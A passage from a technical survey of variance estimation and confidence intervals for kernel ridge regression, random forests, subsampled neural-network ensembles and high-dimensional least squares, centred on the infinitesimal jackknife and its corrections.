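Hable showed that √n(f̂ − f_λ0) converges to a Gaussian process. At a fixed input x0, √n(f̂(x0) − f_λ0(x0)) therefore tends to a normal variable with mean zero, and its variance is ξ² = E[IF(z)(x0)²]. Beyond independent draws from one population, the theorem has four conditions:

- The inputs lie in a closed and bounded set of d-dimensional space.
- The kernel has more than d/2 continuous derivatives. Gaussian, polynomial, exponential and linear kernels all qualify.
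- The loss is convex and twice continuously differentiable in the prediction, and the loss and its slope have finite variance. For squared loss it is enough that E[Y⁴] is finite.
- The penalty approaches λ0 faster than 1/√n, meaning that √n(λ_n − λ0) tends to zero in probability.

Hable first proves that, over a suitable class of functions, sample averages differ from population averages by an approximately Gaussian error of order 1/√n. The kernel's derivatives matter here because they limit how rich that class can be. Hable then shows that the map from a distribution to its penalised fit is Hadamard differentiable. The theorem follows by the functional delta method, which carries a normal limit through a differentiable map.

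The fourth condition is there because the centre of the fit shifts roughly in proportion to λ_n − λ0, and a difference of order 1/√n would make that shift comparable to the standard error. The user may still choose λ_n from the same data, and Hable suggests restricting cross-validation to values between λ0 and λ0 + c/√(n ln n), where c is any positive constant. This restricts the choice very little at any one sample size. With c = 1, n = 1,000 and λ0 = 0.00001, for example, the range extends to 0.012, over a thousand times λ0. A fit with a penalty that large may be centred well away from the target.

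### The infinitesimal jackknife formula

Huang and colleagues worked out the influence at each training point for squared loss (their Theorem B.6). Let r_j be the residual at point j, take λ_n = λ0 = λ, and define the function

M_j(x) = f̂(x) − (r_j/λ) k(x_j, x).

Their formula is

IF_j = k(x0)ᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹M_j − M_j(x0),

where the first M_j stands for the vector of its values at the training inputs.

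The expression simplifies considerably. Let w = (K + nλI)⁻¹k(x0), so that f̂(x0) = Σ w_l y_l. Each w_l is the weight that the prediction puts on response l, the quantity written aᵢ for linear regression. Substituting w and collecting terms gives

IF_j = (r_j/λ)[k(x_j, x0) − Σ w_l k(x_j, x_l)] − [f̂(x0) − Σ w_l f̂(x_l)].

By the definition of w, Kw + nλw = k(x0), so the first bracket equals nλw_j. In the second bracket, f̂(x0) is Σ w_l y_l, which leaves Σ w_l r_l. Therefore

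IF_j = n w_j r_j − Σ w_l r_l,

and the variance estimate is

V_IJ = (1/n²) Σ IF_j² = Σ (w_j r_j − c)², where c = (1/n) Σ w_l r_l.

This is a centred version of the estimate Σ aᵢ²rᵢ² for linear regression. Centring makes no difference in unpenalised least squares, because the residuals are orthogonal to the inputs, which makes Σ aᵢrᵢ zero. A penalty leaves some of the signal in the residuals, so the products w_j r_j no longer sum to zero.

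The three points used earlier to compare the derivative with refitting show the effect. With the kernel xx′, which gives a line through the origin, raising λ from 0 to 1/3 (so that nλ = 1) lowers the slope from 13/14 to 13/15 and the prediction at x0 = 2 from 1.857 to 1.733.

| Point (x, y) | Residual r_j | Weight w_j | w_j r_j | w_j r_j − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.018 | −0.021 |
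| (2, 3) | 1.267 | 0.267 | 0.338 | 0.299 |
| (3, 2) | −0.600 | 0.400 | −0.240 | −0.279 |
| Sum of squares | | | 0.172 | 0.168 |

V_IJ is 0.168, compared with 0.220 for the unpenalised line. The penalty reduces the weights, and it also changes the residuals.

The simplified formula is also easier to compute accurately when λ is small. Huang and colleagues' version then loses precision because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers and divides the result by λ. In either form, most of the computation is factorising an n × n matrix, and the work grows as n³, so Huang and colleagues advise against the method for large datasets. If λ tends to zero and the model comes to interpolate, V_IJ also tends to zero.

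### Consistency of the variance estimate

The interval f̂(x0) ± 1.96√V_IJ has asymptotically exact coverage of f_λ0(x0) if nV_IJ converges to ξ². As in the classical theory, Hadamard differentiability alone does not guarantee this convergence. Huang and colleagues proved it in their Theorem B.7 under Hable's conditions and the additional assumption that the responses are bounded.

The proof compares the influence computed from the sample with the true influence, at all possible points z at once. For a given z, the influence comes from applying S⁻¹ to a function built from the slope of the loss. Three things change when the sample replaces the population: the fitted function at which the slope is evaluated, the distribution over which the second term of IF(z) averages, and S⁻¹ itself. Each change tends to zero. The change in S⁻¹, however, is multiplied by a factor that depends on z, and bounded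 responses keep this factor under control for every z. The estimated influences are then uniformly close to the true ones, and the law of large numbers, applied to the squares of the true influences, completes the argument. (The published proof applies that law to the estimated influences, which change with n, but the uniform bound makes this unnecessary.)

Huang and colleagues write the half-width of the interval with n in the denominator, both in Theorem B.7 and in Theorem B.9, which extends the result to wide networks. The central limit theorem requires √n in the denominator, as in 1.96√V_IJ.

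Hable (2012), in *Asymptotic Confidence Sets for General Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, had already proved a stronger consistency result for squared loss than the one they describe as apparently new. Hable estimated ξ² by replacing the unknown population in its formula with the sample, but did not call the result an infinitesimal jackknife. For squared loss, this estimate is the same centred sum, with λ_n in place of λ0. Hable's proof allows the error in an estimated influence to grow with the size of the response, as long as the growth has finite variance. It therefore requires only a finite E[Y⁴], which allows normal noise, whereas assuming bounded responses excludes it.

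Hable also rules out cases in which the limiting variance is zero. For squared loss and a single prediction, this variance is positive if the response varies at almost every input and k(·, x0) is nonzero somewhere in the region where inputs occur.

Simulations show how quickly the coverage approaches its nominal level. Hable drew inputs uniformly from 0 to 5 and added standard normal noise to

f(x) = log(x + 2) + 0.7 sin(3x) + 0.7 cos(2x).

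The fits used a Gaussian kernel and a logistic loss, which is roughly quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Cross-validation chose the penalty from seven values between 0.00001 and 0.01, and the target used λ0 = 0.00001. Over 5,000 datasets, nominal 95% intervals at x = 3 contained the target 92.7% of the time with 250 points, 94.0% with 500 and 94.7% with 1,000.

Harder tasks needed more data for good coverage. A joint confidence set for the target's values at seven inputs had 79.4% coverage with 250 points and 93.0% with 1,000. For the slope of the target at x = 3, coverage rose from 84.0% to 91.5%. All these figures measure coverage of f_λ0, so they test the normal approximation and the variance estimate but not the bias.

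### The gap between the target and the regression function

The bias of kernel ridge regression has a simple form in the right coordinates. Let T be the operator that turns a function g into

(Tg)(x) = E[k(x, X) g(X)],

with eigenfunctions φ_j and eigenvalues μ_j, and suppose that f = Σ c_jφ_j with every μ_j positive. The regularised target is then

f_λ0 = Σ [μ_j/(μ_j + λ0)] c_jφ_j,

and its difference from f at x0 is

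f_λ0(x0) − f(x0) = −Σ [λ0/(μ_j + λ0)] c_jφ_j(x0).

This difference does not depend on n. Components with large eigenvalues are almost unchanged, while those with eigenvalues well below λ0 nearly disappear. With common smooth kernels, the components that nearly disappear are the rapidly varying ones, so the target smooths away sharp peaks even with unlimited data. T also depends on the distribution of the inputs. Two populations with the same regression function can therefore have different regularised targets, and exact coverage for one target does not directly establish coverage for the other.

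In Hable's simulation the target differed from f by at most about 0.091, which Hable considered small enough to ignore for practical purposes. Whether that is reasonable depends on the sample size. With 250, 500 and 1,000 points, the intervals at x = 3 had average lengths of 0.61, 0.44 and 0.32, which imply standard errors of about 0.16, 0.11 and 0.08. If the standard errors were the same at the input where the target differs most from f, a 95% interval there would contain f about 91%, 87% and 80% of the time. With 4,000 points the standard error would be half that at 1,000, and coverage would be about 39%.

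Huang and colleagues recommend making λ0 very small so that the gap becomes negligible, but this weakens the other part of the argument. In kernel ridge regression the leverages are the diagonal entries of K(K + nλI)⁻¹, and their sum acts as an effective number of parameters. For the Gaussian kernel, the diagonal entries of K are all 1, so the sum is at most 1/λ. With λ fixed, the average leverage is at most 1/(nλ) and tends to zero as n grows, which is how a model with infinite p can behave like one with fixed p. If λ is tiny, n may have to be very large before the average leverage gets close to zero.

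As an illustration, suppose that μ_j = j⁻⁴, roughly the rate for a one-dimensional kernel that penalises second derivatives. The approximate consequences for 1,000 training points are:

| λ | First component to lose more than half its size | Effective number of parameters | Average leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6th | 6 | 0.006 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 18th | 19 | 0.019 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 57th | 62 | 0.062 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 178th | 197 | 0.197 |

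Reducing λ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ preserves far more detail in the target, but the fit also absorbs more of the noise. At λ = 10⁻⁹, the mean squared noise left in the residuals is only about 75% of σ². If leverage is similar at all points and the fit misses little of the signal, V_IJ will be about a quarter too small, and a nominal 95% interval will cover even the regularised target only about 91% of the time.

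### Letting the penalty shrink with the sample

The obvious remedy is to let λ_n tend to zero as n grows. Christmann and Steinwart proved that the prediction error then approaches the best achievable, provided that the loss is squared, the kernel is sufficiently flexible, nλ_n⁴ tends to infinity and the responses have finite variance. But Hable's theorem no longer applies, because it requires λ_n to have a positive limit. The bound 1/(2λ) on the inverse Hessian grows without limit, and the variance of √n f̂(x0) typically does too, so √n f̂(x0) has no fixed normal distribution to converge to.

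Hable argued that no comparable theorem about f itself can hold for every distribution, because an estimator may approach the truth arbitrarily slowly for some distributions, by the no-free-lunch theorem.

Even for a smooth f, the penalty that is best for prediction is too large for a valid confidence interval. With μ_j = j⁻⁴, the standard error is proportional to λ^(−1/8)/√n, and the bias is proportional to λ if f is smooth enough. Mean squared error is then smallest when λ is proportional to n^(−4/9), which keeps the ratio of bias to standard error constant. Undersmoothing means letting λ shrink faster than this. If λ is proportional to n^(−1/2), the ratio tends to zero, but only as n^(−1/16), so a thousandfold increase in data reduces it by about a third.

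The alternative is to estimate the bias and subtract it. The centring term Σ w_l r_l already provides an estimate, since it is what the model would predict at x0 if trained on its own residuals. Adding it to f̂(x0), which is called twicing, reduces the lost fraction of component j from λ/(μ_j + λ) to the square of that value. In the three-point example, twicing raises the prediction from 1.733 to 1.849, close to the unpenalised value of 1.857. It helps little with components whose eigenvalues are far below λ, because almost all of each component is still lost. The corrected prediction also weights the responses differently, so it needs its own variance estimate.

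Singh and Vijaykumar, whose paper first circulated in 2023 and reached its latest draft in July 2026, developed confidence bands for the case where λ tends to zero. A band is meant to contain the whole function at once, so it is wider than a set of separate intervals. They write √n(f̂ − f) as the sum of √n times an average of independent random functions, a remainder, and the bias √n(f_λ − f). The first part has no fixed limit, so they approximate it by a Gaussian process that changes with n. This requires the jth eigenvalue of T to fall at least as fast as a power of j, which keeps the effective number of parameters low. A smoothness assumption on f controls the bias. They also assume bounded noise, with a variance bounded away from zero at every input.

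The width of the band comes from a bootstrap that multiplies the training points' contributions by random numbers, without refitting the model. The multipliers are anti-symmetric, which cancels the bias that the penalty introduces into the contributions. Subtracting c in the infinitesimal jackknife formula serves the same purpose. If f lies outside H and the bias does not vanish, the method still gives valid inference for f_λ.

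Singh and Vijaykumar's guarantee is slightly weaker than asymptotically exact coverage. A nominal 95% band contains f with probability at least 95%, up to an error that vanishes as n grows. In hard cases, they show only that narrowing the band by a fraction 1/log n would reduce coverage to 95% or below, up to a similar error. At n = 1,000 that fraction is about 14%, so a band could be noticeably wider than necessary. Earlier results were more restricted. They report that a 2013 paper by Shang and Cheng treated splines with inputs spread uniformly over an interval. In 2017, Yang and colleagues assumed uniformly bounded eigenfunctions, a condition that appears to exclude the Gaussian kernel in two dimensions.

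*Uniform inference for kernel instrumental variable regression* (2025) constructs such bands for a method that estimates causal effects when unmeasured factors influence both the input and the response. The earlier kernel ridge results do not apply to this method because it must also undo an averaging step, which can amplify small errors in the data.

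## Variance estimates for ensembles, from random forests in 2014 to subsampled networks

For kernel ridge regression and other models fitted by minimising a loss, the infinitesimal jackknife requires the second derivative of that loss. A decision tree, which splits the inputs into regions and predicts the average response in each, has no such derivative, and a small change in the data weights can move a split abruptly. But an average of many trees trained on resampled data changes smoothly, and its variance can be estimated from a record of which points were used to train each tree. Bradley Efron derived the formula for this estimate in a 2012 report, which appeared in a journal in 2014.

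### Influence as a covariance

Bagging trains B models, each on its own bootstrap sample, and averages their predictions. Let N_i be the number of times a bootstrap sample contains point i, and let t be the prediction at x0 from the model trained on that sample. As B grows, the ensemble's prediction at x0 approaches E\*[t], where E\* denotes the average over bootstrap samples of the training data.

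Now let the draws favour some points, choosing point i with probability w_i/Σw_j. A sample with counts N_1, …, N_n then has probability proportional to

Π (w_i/Σw_j)^N_i.

At equal weights of 1/n, the logarithm of this expression has derivative n(N_i − 1) with respect to w_i. The weights affect how likely each sample is, but not what a model predicts once it has trained on that sample. The influence of point i is therefore

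IF_i = E\*[n(N_i − 1)t] = n Cov\*(N_i, t),

because N_i averages 1. Putting this into the usual formula gives

V_IJ = (1/n²) Σ IF_i² = Σ Cov\*(N_i, t)².

A point has a large influence if ensemble members that drew it more often make noticeably higher or lower predictions. The derivation does not require differentiating the model, so the members can be trees, stepwise regressions or neural networks. For the sample mean, the covariance is (x_i − x̄)/n, which reproduces Jaeckel's result.

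The result is the variance of the ensemble's prediction, and a single member usually varies much more.

### Correcting for a finite number of members

With B members, the estimate of each covariance is

Ĉ_i = (1/B) Σ_b (N_bi − 1)(t_b − t̄),

where b labels the members and t̄ is their average prediction. Even a point with no influence gets a nonzero Ĉ_i by chance, and squaring makes every such error positive. If the members' predictions have variance v, each Ĉ_i has error variance of about v/B, so the sum of n squares is too large by about nv/B. Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, subtract this amount:

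V_IJ-U = Σ Ĉ_i² − nv/B.

The correction can be larger than the variance being estimated. Suppose n = 1,000, v = 1 and the ensemble's true variance is 0.1. The uncorrected estimate averages about 1.1 with 1,000 members and 0.2 with 10,000. After the correction, the remaining random error has a standard deviation of about 0.05 with 1,000 members and 0.008 with 10,000. In general, the number of members needed is proportional to n^1.5 without the correction and to n with it.

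Random forests also restrict each split to a few randomly chosen input variables. Wager and colleagues point out that this extra randomness leaves the covariances unchanged on average, because it is independent of the draws. It does increase v, and therefore the number of members needed. The same applies to the random starting values of networks.

The ensemble version of the jackknife compares the average over all members with the average over those trained without point i. It needs about 1.7 times as many members as the infinitesimal jackknife for the same accuracy. Efron and Stein's decomposition shows that the jackknife overcounts the variance due to interactions between points, while the infinitesimal jackknife leaves out nearly all of it. The mean of the two estimates counts interactions between pairs of points correctly and overcounts only those among three or more. On a prostate cancer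 dataset, the jackknife estimate was 0.093 and the infinitesimal jackknife estimate was 0.067, which suggests a value near 0.08. In simulations, averaging the two removed most of the bias, but the infinitesimal jackknife alone had the lower mean squared error because it was much more stable.

Tests on real data showed that standard errors are a poor guide to bias. In spam detection, a forest that chose each split from only 5 of the 57 variables gave stable predictions, with nearly all standard errors below 0.1. But it made only tentative predictions for many e-mails that a forest choosing from 19 variables classified confidently. Wager and colleagues concluded that bias was limiting the first forest's performance. In a test on fuel economy, a forest's prediction for the 1982 Dodge Rampage, a cross between a car and a truck, was almost exactly right but had a standard error of 2 miles per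 gallon.

When a prediction is the sum of two fitted models' outputs, the influence of point i is IF_i⁽¹⁾ + IF_i⁽²⁾, and the variance includes the covariance term (2/n²) Σ IF_i⁽¹⁾IF_i⁽²⁾. Ghosal, Zhou and Hooker (2022), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models*, use these covariances for models built in stages, such as a forest fitted to the errors of a regression, and to compare models trained on the same data. They also try the approach on neural networks.

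### Subsamples and U-statistics

Most proofs concern ensembles whose members train on r distinct points, drawn without replacement. Let J_i be 1 if a subsample contains point i and 0 otherwise. As r approaches n, J_i hardly varies, so its covariance with the prediction shrinks even if the point's influence does not. The sample mean shows how to compensate. If each member is the average of r points, then

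Cov\*(J_i, t) = (n − r)(x_i − x̄)/(n(n − 1)).

The estimate

V_IJ = [n(n − 1)/(n − r)²] Σ Cov\*(J_i, t)²

then equals the textbook variance estimate exactly. The factor is about 4 when r is half of n, and 13 when r = 436 and n = 600.

The average of a symmetric function over all subsets of size r is a U-statistic, a type of estimate that statisticians have studied since the 1940s. Let ξ be the covariance between the predictions of two members that share exactly one training point. The part of the ensemble's prediction that is a sum of single-point effects has variance r²ξ/n. The remainder, which comes from interactions between points, has variance of at most (r/n)² Var(t). Comparing the two, the single-point part dominates if

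Var(t)/(nξ) → 0.

The central limit theorem then applies to a sum of independent terms, and the infinitesimal jackknife estimates the variance of that sum.

*Asymptotic Theory for Random Forests* (2014) showed that predictions from a large class of subsampled forests are consistent and that the infinitesimal jackknife can estimate their variance. In 2018, Wager and Athey extended the theory to confidence intervals for the true regression function. Their result requires "honest" trees, which choose splits with one part of the data and average responses with another. It also requires the subsample size to grow as a power of the sample size n, with an exponent below 1 but large enough to control bias.

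Juergens (2025), in *Jackknife Variance Estimation for Hájek-Dominated Generalized U-Statistics*, proved that the ordinary jackknife is also consistent when single-point effects dominate, provided that no small group of points dominates the sum of squared effects. The proof allows for random training and randomly selected subsamples. With M subsamples on average, it requires n/(Mrξ) → 0. Since rξ cannot exceed the variance of one member, M must grow faster than n if that variance is bounded. Juergens applied the result to a nearest-neighbour method, for which r only has to grow more slowly than n.

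### Ensembles of networks

Fei and Li (2024), in *U-Learning for Prediction Inference via Combinatory Multi-Subsampling*, applied the subsampling formula to the lasso (a penalised linear regression) and to neural networks. Meng and Li (2025), in *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models*, extended it to binary and count responses and called it the Ensemble Subsampling Method. They took the subsampling factor from *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2021) and added a correction for the finite number of networks. The table gives their simulation results for nominal 95% intervals.

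| Method | Training points | Subsample size r | Networks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-learning | 200 or 600 | n^0.8 to n^0.95 (69 to 436) | 300 | 88.1–98.3% |
| Ensemble Subsampling Method | 400 or 700 | n^0.8 to n^0.9 (121 to 364) | 1,400 | 88.6–94.6% |
| The same, with deeper, narrower networks | 400 or 700 | n^0.8 to n^0.9 (121 to 364) | 1,400 | 86.1–93.4% |

The U-learning figures should be read with caution. For one test function with 600 training points, the average absolute error was 0.416, larger than the intervals' average half-width of 0.333, yet 96.1% of the intervals reportedly contained the true value. Both can be true only if the average error in the other 3.9% of cases was above 2, even though the predictions' standard deviation across training sets was 0.128.

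The standard errors are also surprisingly accurate. Fei and Li assume that n/B tends to zero and do not correct for the number of networks, but they used 300 networks (B) for 600 points (n). When single-point effects dominate, the uncorrected formula gives on average about 1 + n/B times the true variance. With n/B = 2, the variance estimates would be about three times the true variance, and the standard errors about 70% too large. The reported standard errors range from 7% too small to 33% too large, so the calculations may have included a correction that the published formula omits.

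Meng and Li's results fit the theory better. With 700 points and 1,400 networks, the uncorrected standard errors should be at least 22% too large. For binary responses and r = n^0.9, the uncorrected standard error was 0.40, and the correction reduced it to 0.31, the same as the actual standard deviation. Their correction estimates the noise in each covariance from the variation among networks, without assuming that a network's prediction is nearly independent of whether its subsample included a particular point.

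In the same test, the subsampling intervals averaged 0.26 in length and had 92.9% coverage, while intervals from an ordinary bootstrap of networks averaged 0.40 and had 96.7% coverage. Meng and Li acknowledge that uncorrected or bootstrap intervals may sometimes be preferable, since the correction can lead to slight undercoverage.

Fei and Li assume that ξ stays above some positive constant as r grows. This is impossible if the members' predictions have bounded variance, because a member's variance includes the single-point effects of its r points and is therefore at least rξ. Meng and Li avoid this contradiction by assuming that ξ shrinks slightly faster than 1/r. They describe this as a technical condition, not a precise characterisation of neural networks, and list relaxing it as future work.

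Both theories also assume that training nearly reaches the lowest possible loss, and that the number of nonzero parameters grows more slowly than the number of data points. The networks in Meng and Li's main simulations had about 9,700 parameters and were each trained on at most 364 points. Early stopping, dropout and a penalty on large weights kept them from fitting the data too closely, and Meng and Li argue that such techniques make a network approximately sparse. The good coverage is therefore evidence about regularised over-parameterised networks, but the theorem does not directly apply to them.

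*Generalized Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements* (Li, 2026) covers data in which each independent unit, such as a patient, contributes several observations. Each network trains on all the observations from r randomly chosen units, and the covariance formula is based on which units each network includes. Li proves consistency when r/n stays below a constant less than 1 and B/n tends to infinity. The main assumption is that each network's prediction is an average of one contribution per unit plus a remainder that is small compared with that average. The remainder includes the randomness of training, so procedural variability must be small compared with data variability even in a single network. Li's simulations report only prediction error, not coverage.

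### The cost in trained networks

All these results require the number of networks to grow at least in proportion to the number of data points. Meng and Li used two or more networks per point in their simulations. To estimate the risk of readmission for 2,632 intensive-care patients, they trained 3,000 networks in each of five rounds of cross-validation. Their intervals averaged 0.123 in length, compared with 0.225 for a random forest that ranked patients equally well. The true risks are unknown, so it is impossible to check whether the shorter intervals had adequate coverage.

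The networks can train in parallel, and one ensemble provides intervals at every test input. Training is fast when the networks are small. Fei and Li trained 300 in about two minutes on 30 processor cores. With a million training points, however, the same theory would require a million networks or more, each trained on a large part of the data. Methods that retrain only a few networks avoid this, but their intervals are generally wider.

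### Bias when each member sees part of the data

Averaging networks trained on subsamples of r of the n data points reduces variance but leaves the bias of a single such network unchanged. The variance of the average over all subsamples is at most r/n times the variance of one network, so the ratio of bias to standard error is at least √(n/r) times as large for the ensemble as for one network.

With n = 700, this multiplier is 1.9 for r = n^0.8 and 1.4 for r = n^0.9. If a member's bias is half its standard error, the coverage of its own interval would fall only to 92%, but the ensemble's interval would have coverage of at most 84% for r = n^0.8 and at most 89% for r = n^0.9.

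Meng and Li's count data show the same pattern. With 400 points and r = n^0.8, the average bias on the log scale was −0.32, almost as large as the standard deviation of 0.35, and coverage was 88.6%. Raising r to n^0.9 reduced the bias to −0.14 and increased coverage to 94.3%. For the deeper networks, they attribute the lower coverage to bias, because the estimated standard errors remained accurate.

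The theory therefore sets a minimum subsample size r. For a twice-differentiable function of four inputs, Meng and Li require r to grow faster than n^0.67, and for ten inputs, faster than n^0.78. They also need to assume that a member's bias at x0 is at most a constant multiple of the smallest error that any network in the class could achieve there. This assumption removes most of the estimation bias.

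A proof that networks have small average error over all inputs cannot replace this assumption. Li gives the example of an error that equals 1 at x0 and falls to zero within a distance h. As h shrinks, the average squared error tends to zero, but the error at x0 remains 1.

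## What happens as parameters approach and outnumber the data

Variance formulas based on a single fit take far less computation than ensembles, but they become less accurate as the number of parameters p grows relative to the number of points n. For least squares, this loss of accuracy can be calculated because every quantity has a closed form.

### Least squares when p is a fixed share of n

For least squares, the infinitesimal jackknife variance is Σaᵢ²rᵢ², where aᵢ is the weight of response i in the prediction and rᵢ is its residual. Suppose the linear model is true, the noise has variance σ² at every point, and the inputs are normally distributed. When the number of observations n and the number of parameters p are both large, the leverages hᵢ are nearly equal, so each is close to p/n. The expected squared residual, σ²(1 − hᵢ), is then about σ²(1 − p/n).

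The true variance is Σaᵢ²σ². The infinitesimal jackknife estimate is too small, at about 1 − p/n times this value. The jackknife divides each residual by 1 − hᵢ, which makes its estimate too large, at about 1/(1 − p/n) times the true variance.

The case of a single coefficient, with independent standard normal inputs, makes the pattern plain:

| Quantity | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| True variance | σ²/[n(1 − p/n)] |
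| Infinitesimal jackknife, on average | σ²/n |
| Jackknife, on average | σ²/[n(1 − p/n)²] |

The infinitesimal jackknife gives a variance of σ²/n for the coefficient, whatever the value of p. That would be the variance if all the other coefficients were known, so the estimate omits the variance added by estimating them. At p/n = 0.9, the true variance is ten times σ²/n, and the delete-one jackknife estimate is a hundred times σ²/n.

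El Karoui and Purdom (2015), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, proved the jackknife result for least squares with normally distributed inputs, which may be correlated, and independent errors of equal variance. If p/n tends to a limit κ below 1, the expected jackknife variance divided by the true variance tends to 1/(1 − κ). This holds for any fixed combination of the coefficients, and so for a prediction at any fixed x0.

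They also simulated 1,000 datasets at each ratio p/n, each with 500 points, standard normal inputs and standard normal errors, and built 95% intervals for the first coefficient. They tested the residual bootstrap, which adds randomly drawn residuals to the fitted values and refits the model, but not the infinitesimal jackknife. The residual bootstrap's variance estimate is also about 1 − p/n times the true variance, so it serves as a check on the calculation. The table compares the theory with their results.

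| p/n | Jackknife ÷ true variance: theory | Simulated median | Jackknife coverage: theory | Simulated | Infinitesimal jackknife coverage: theory | Residual bootstrap coverage: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 96.1% | 96.6% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.41 | 98.1% | 97.9% | 89.9% | 90.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% |

The jackknife does worse with other loss functions. With the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, the median overestimate was 17% at p/n = 0.1 and a factor of 2.7 at p/n = 0.5. El Karoui and Purdom summarise the overestimate for the two losses together as 10–15% at the lower ratio and a factor of 2 to 2.5 at the higher one. With absolute-error loss, which has a corner at zero, the jackknife variance was twice the true value at p/n = 0.01 and 14 times the true value at p/n = 0.5.

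These errors are large because the derivative no longer approximates refitting. *Refined Inference for Asymptotically Linear Estimators with Non-Negligible Second-Order Remainders* (2026) splits each leave-one-out change into an influence term and a change in the remainder. In least squares, the two parts are equal at a leverage of 0.5, so the derivative captures only half the change.

The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples whole data points, does not solve this problem. At p/n = 0.5, El Karoui and Purdom's median bootstrap variance was 2.8 times the true variance, and all 1,000 of their bootstrap intervals contained the coefficient. Above p/n ≈ 0.63 the method fails completely, because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original points, too few to determine p coefficients.

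### Whether the estimate is still normal

A corrected variance is useful only if the estimate is also close to normal. Lei, Bickel and El Karoui (2016), in *Asymptotics For High Dimensional Regression M-Estimates*, proved that individual coefficients are approximately normal for many fixed sets of inputs when p/n tends to a limit below 1. One exception is when the inputs only indicate which of p groups a point belongs to. If p/n = 0.5, each coefficient is then an average of about two responses, which is too few to rely on the central limit theorem.

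Predictions at the training inputs are another exception, as Peter Huber showed in 1973. The prediction at training input xᵢ puts weight hᵢ on response i. Its total variance is hᵢσ², and the noise in that one response contributes hᵢ²σ², which is a share of hᵢ. At p/n = 0.5, half the variance therefore comes from one draw of the noise, so non-normal noise makes the prediction non-normal too.

Assuming that p is a fixed share of n can be useful even with little data. Lei and colleagues took the distribution of a coefficient fitted to 50 points with Huber loss and compared it with two approximations from samples of 1,000, one with the same p and the other with the same p/n. When the errors were normal, the approximation with the same p/n was closer at every ratio from 0.1 to 0.9.

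### Corrections and unequal noise

With normal inputs and equal noise, the infinitesimal jackknife variance can be corrected by dividing it by 1 − p/n, and the jackknife variance by multiplying it by the same factor. In El Karoui and Purdom's simulations, the corrected jackknife intervals had the right coverage. But the correction gave little improvement when each input vector was also multiplied by its own random number, because some points then have much higher leverage than others and no single factor suits them all.

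Dividing each squared residual by its own 1 − hᵢ solves this problem as long as the noise variance is the same everywhere. If it differs between points, each residual also contains noise from other points. Write σᵢ² for the noise variance at point i, and sᵢ² for a weighted average of the noise variances at the other points. For fixed inputs,

E[rᵢ²] = (1 − hᵢ)²σᵢ² + hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)sᵢ².

Dividing the expected squared residual at point i by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the point's leverage, gives (1 − hᵢ)σᵢ² + hᵢsᵢ². Here σᵢ² is the noise variance at point i and sᵢ² is a weighted average of the noise variances at the other points. At a leverage of 0.5, half the weight in this estimate of σᵢ² falls on the other points. The jackknife divides by (1 − hᵢ)² instead, which gives σᵢ² + sᵢ²hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). This is never below σᵢ², so the jackknife tends to make intervals too wide rather than too narrow, whatever the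 pattern of the noise.

Cattaneo, Jansson and Newey (2015), in *Inference in Linear Regression Models with Many Covariates and Heteroskedasticity*, proved large-sample versions of these results for a few coefficients of interest in a regression with many control variables. The infinitesimal jackknife form, HC0, is generally inconsistent unless the number of controls divided by n tends to zero, while HC3, which uses leave-one-out residuals, gives valid but conservative intervals. Even a cubic polynomial in ten variables has 286 terms, so with 1,000 points p/n is 0.286, and the HC0 variance estimate would be about 29% too small if the leverages were similar.

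Their own estimator treats the formula for E[rᵢ²] as n linear equations in the n unknown noise variances, replaces each expectation with the observed squared residual, and solves. Each solution is a poor estimate of the noise variance at one point, but the weighted sum of all n is consistent. The equations have a unique solution if every leverage is below one half, because the coefficient on each equation's own unknown, (1 − hᵢ)², then exceeds the sum of its other coefficients, hᵢ(1 − hᵢ). Consistency requires a slightly stronger condition. Since the average leverage is p/n, the method needs fewer than half as many covariates as data points. In a study that follows people over time and gives each person a separate intercept, it needs at least three observations per person.

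Two recent papers study corrections for particular estimators. *Asymptotic Inference for Constrained Regression* (2025) adapts El Karoui and Purdom's proof to derive a rescaling of the jackknife variance for least squares with constraints on the coefficients. *High-Dimensional Variance Estimation for the Generalized Regression Estimator* (2026) covers survey estimates that use regression on auxiliary variables. It finds that the standard variance estimates are significantly biased when there are many auxiliary variables, and studies a version that replaces residuals with leave-one-out residuals.

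### How fast p can grow in nonlinear models

For least-squares predictions with evenly spread leverages, both variance estimates become accurate as p/n tends to zero. The known guarantee for nonlinear models requires a stricter condition. In *When is it worthwhile to jackknife?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2024) studied smooth functions of parameters that solve estimating equations, such as a gradient set to zero. They proved that the jackknife variance is consistent if p^a/n tends to zero for some a > 3/2. They point out that consistency is known to fail when p/n stays bounded away from zero, so the condition could be relaxed only a little.

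Bias limits the number of parameters more tightly. In a nonlinear problem, bias is typically of order p/n and the standard error is of order 1/√n, so their ratio is of order p/√n. An interval centred on the ordinary estimate therefore needs p²/n to tend to zero. Quenouille's correction removes the leading part of this bias, and an interval centred on the corrected estimate needs only the p^(3/2)/n condition. In an example with 400 points and 20 coefficients, the estimated squared length of the coefficient vector had a large upward bias, which the correction removed.

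With 10,000 points, p² reaches n at 100 parameters and p^(3/2) reaches n at about 464. These figures only indicate the scale, because the theorems also contain large powers of log n. The theorems also assume that a matrix of derivatives (the Hessian, for a loss) stays well away from singular. A network with more parameters than data points is far outside this range.

### The collapse at interpolation

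When p reaches n, least squares without a penalty generally interpolates the data, so the residuals are zero and the infinitesimal jackknife variance is zero too. Every leverage equals 1, so the formula for the leave-one-out residual, rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), becomes zero divided by zero.

A small penalty shows what happens in the limit. In kernel ridge regression, the infinitesimal jackknife variance is the sum of squares of w_j r_j, weight times residual, after subtracting the average. The residuals and leverages are

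rᵢ = nλ[(K + nλI)⁻¹y]ᵢ and 1 − hᵢ = nλ[(K + nλI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

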